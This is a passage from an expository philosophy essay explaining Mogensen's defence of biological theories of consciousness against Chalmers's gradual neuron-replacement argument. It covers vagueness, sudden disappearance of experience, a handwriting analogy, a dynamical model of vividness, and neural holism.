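Experience doesn't suddenly disappear either, in a sense that some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose that it would be acceptable to draw the line for "brain activity" anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent neural tissue. Philosophers call each way of drawing it a sharpening. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening and false if it is false on every one, and otherwise it is neither. If the possible lines are evenly spread, a system with p per cent neural tissue counts as having brain activity on a proportion

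(p − 30) / 40

of the sharpenings, for p between 30 and 70. At 80 per cent it has E on all of them, at 50 per cent on half, and at 20 per cent on none. Replacing one neuron changes the verdict on only a minute proportion of the sharpenings, so there is no particular neuron of which it is true that replacing it ends the experience.

The proportion measures how close it is to being true that Joe has E, not how strong his experience is. Mogensen contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's suggestion that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original's but there is less of it. He points out that Bostrom's suggestion doesn't answer Chalmers, because if the quality stays the same throughout the series, Robot is conscious, and if it stays the same until the last step, experience suddenly disappears.

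Chalmers could reply that consciousness has no borderline cases, so there either is or isn't something it is like to be Joe. Mogensen acknowledges that many philosophers share this intuition, including Searle and Tye, but he finds few explicit arguments for it. Life developed gradually from single cells to human beings, so he finds a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious life incredible. If there are no borderline cases, he thinks the only alternatives to such a boundary are extreme views, such as that everything is conscious or that nothing is.

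He also says that assuming a sharp boundary is "close to question-begging" here. Brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity has good reason to think consciousness has borderline cases too.

If consciousness is brain activity, whatever is true of one is true of the other, which is the principle about identity that Kripke used. So if brain activity has borderline cases and consciousness has none, consciousness isn't brain activity. Someone with independent grounds for thinking that consciousness has no borderline cases would have a legitimate argument against biological theories, but imagining neurons replaced by chips would add nothing to it.

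### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Some philosophers think that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. If so, there is one neuron whose replacement turns brain activity into something else, and vivid experience disappears all at once. Even the account with sharpenings has a similar result, because every sharpening puts the line somewhere. It is therefore true that *some* replacement ends the experience, although this isn't true of any particular replacement. Mogensen therefore also defends sudden disappearance.

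He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes don't become any less bright. As long as there is a sentence, its content stays the same while its vehicle, the marks on the paper, deteriorates.

Mogensen suggests that an experience could deteriorate in the same way. It would go on presenting bright red uniforms until too little of it was left to present anything. Its sudden end would then be no more mysterious than the point at which the pencil no longer leaves a sentence. Joe would also be right about how the uniforms look to him. He might not notice that the experience itself had changed, but this wouldn't be surprising, because people who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky usually end up attending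 to the blue of the sky.

This works best for colours and sounds. It is harder to apply to the headache, because how much a headache hurts doesn't so obviously depend on what it represents. If the pain itself could weaken while Joe went on complaining as before, his mistake would be just as strange.

Mogensen prefers his analogy to a mathematical defence of sudden disappearance that Sebastián and Martínez published in 2024. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

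dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. While L is above −1/4, H can remain steady at a value above about 0.7. Once L falls below −1/4, the only steady value is zero, so replacing one more neuron can make experience collapse. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way to zero, and the equation alone doesn't tell us whether it does so quickly.

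### Replacing the visual neurons first

If surgeons replaced all the neurons that handle vision before any others, instead of replacing neurons evenly across the brain, one might expect Joe to still hear the crowd but have no visual experience. He would then clearly be conscious and clearly be wrong about his experience, and Mogensen concedes that Chalmers's argument would still work in this case.

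To avoid this, he must also assume what he calls neural holism, the view that activity in one part of the network is conscious only as part of a whole-brain pattern of the right kind. The neurons that handle sound then can't produce an experience of the crowd by themselves. Either the whole pattern counts as brain activity and Joe has all of E, or it doesn't and he has none of it, or it is indeterminate whether he has any.

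This doesn't imply that people with damage to the visual cortex have no experience. Their brains still produce a whole-brain pattern, but it contains no visual information. Joe's chips contribute visual information to the pattern, so his pattern is the original one in partly different material.

But holism implies that Joe has E in full, including the bright red, even after chips have replaced all his visual neurons, as long as enough of his brain is still neural for the whole pattern to clearly count as brain activity. An identity theorist who thought that silicon was the wrong material for seeing red may find this odd consequence unwelcome.

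Mogensen derives neural holism from the more general view that the parts of a person's experience at a given moment are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. One reason to believe this general view is that it explains why the things we see, hear and feel at the same time form a single overall experience. Chalmers accepts the general view, with some reservations, so he can't easily object to this part of the reply.

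Block can't use the reply, because he favours a theory like Lamme's, on which activity in one region can be conscious by itself. On such a theory, replacing the visual neurons first might well leave Joe blind without his noticing. But the same theory gives Block a reason to doubt that people always know what they are experiencing, so he can reject Chalmers's premise about introspection instead.

Mogensen accepts that someone can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories, since holism doesn't follow from the claim that experience is brain activity. But a defender of Chalmers's argument needs a reason to reject holism that, unlike a theory such as Lamme's, doesn't also undermine trust in introspection. Geoffrey Lee argues against holism without depending on such theories, although Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's argument.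 If Lee's argument or another like it succeeds, identity theorists can't rely on vagueness alone and will have to argue, as Block does, that Joe's introspection fails.
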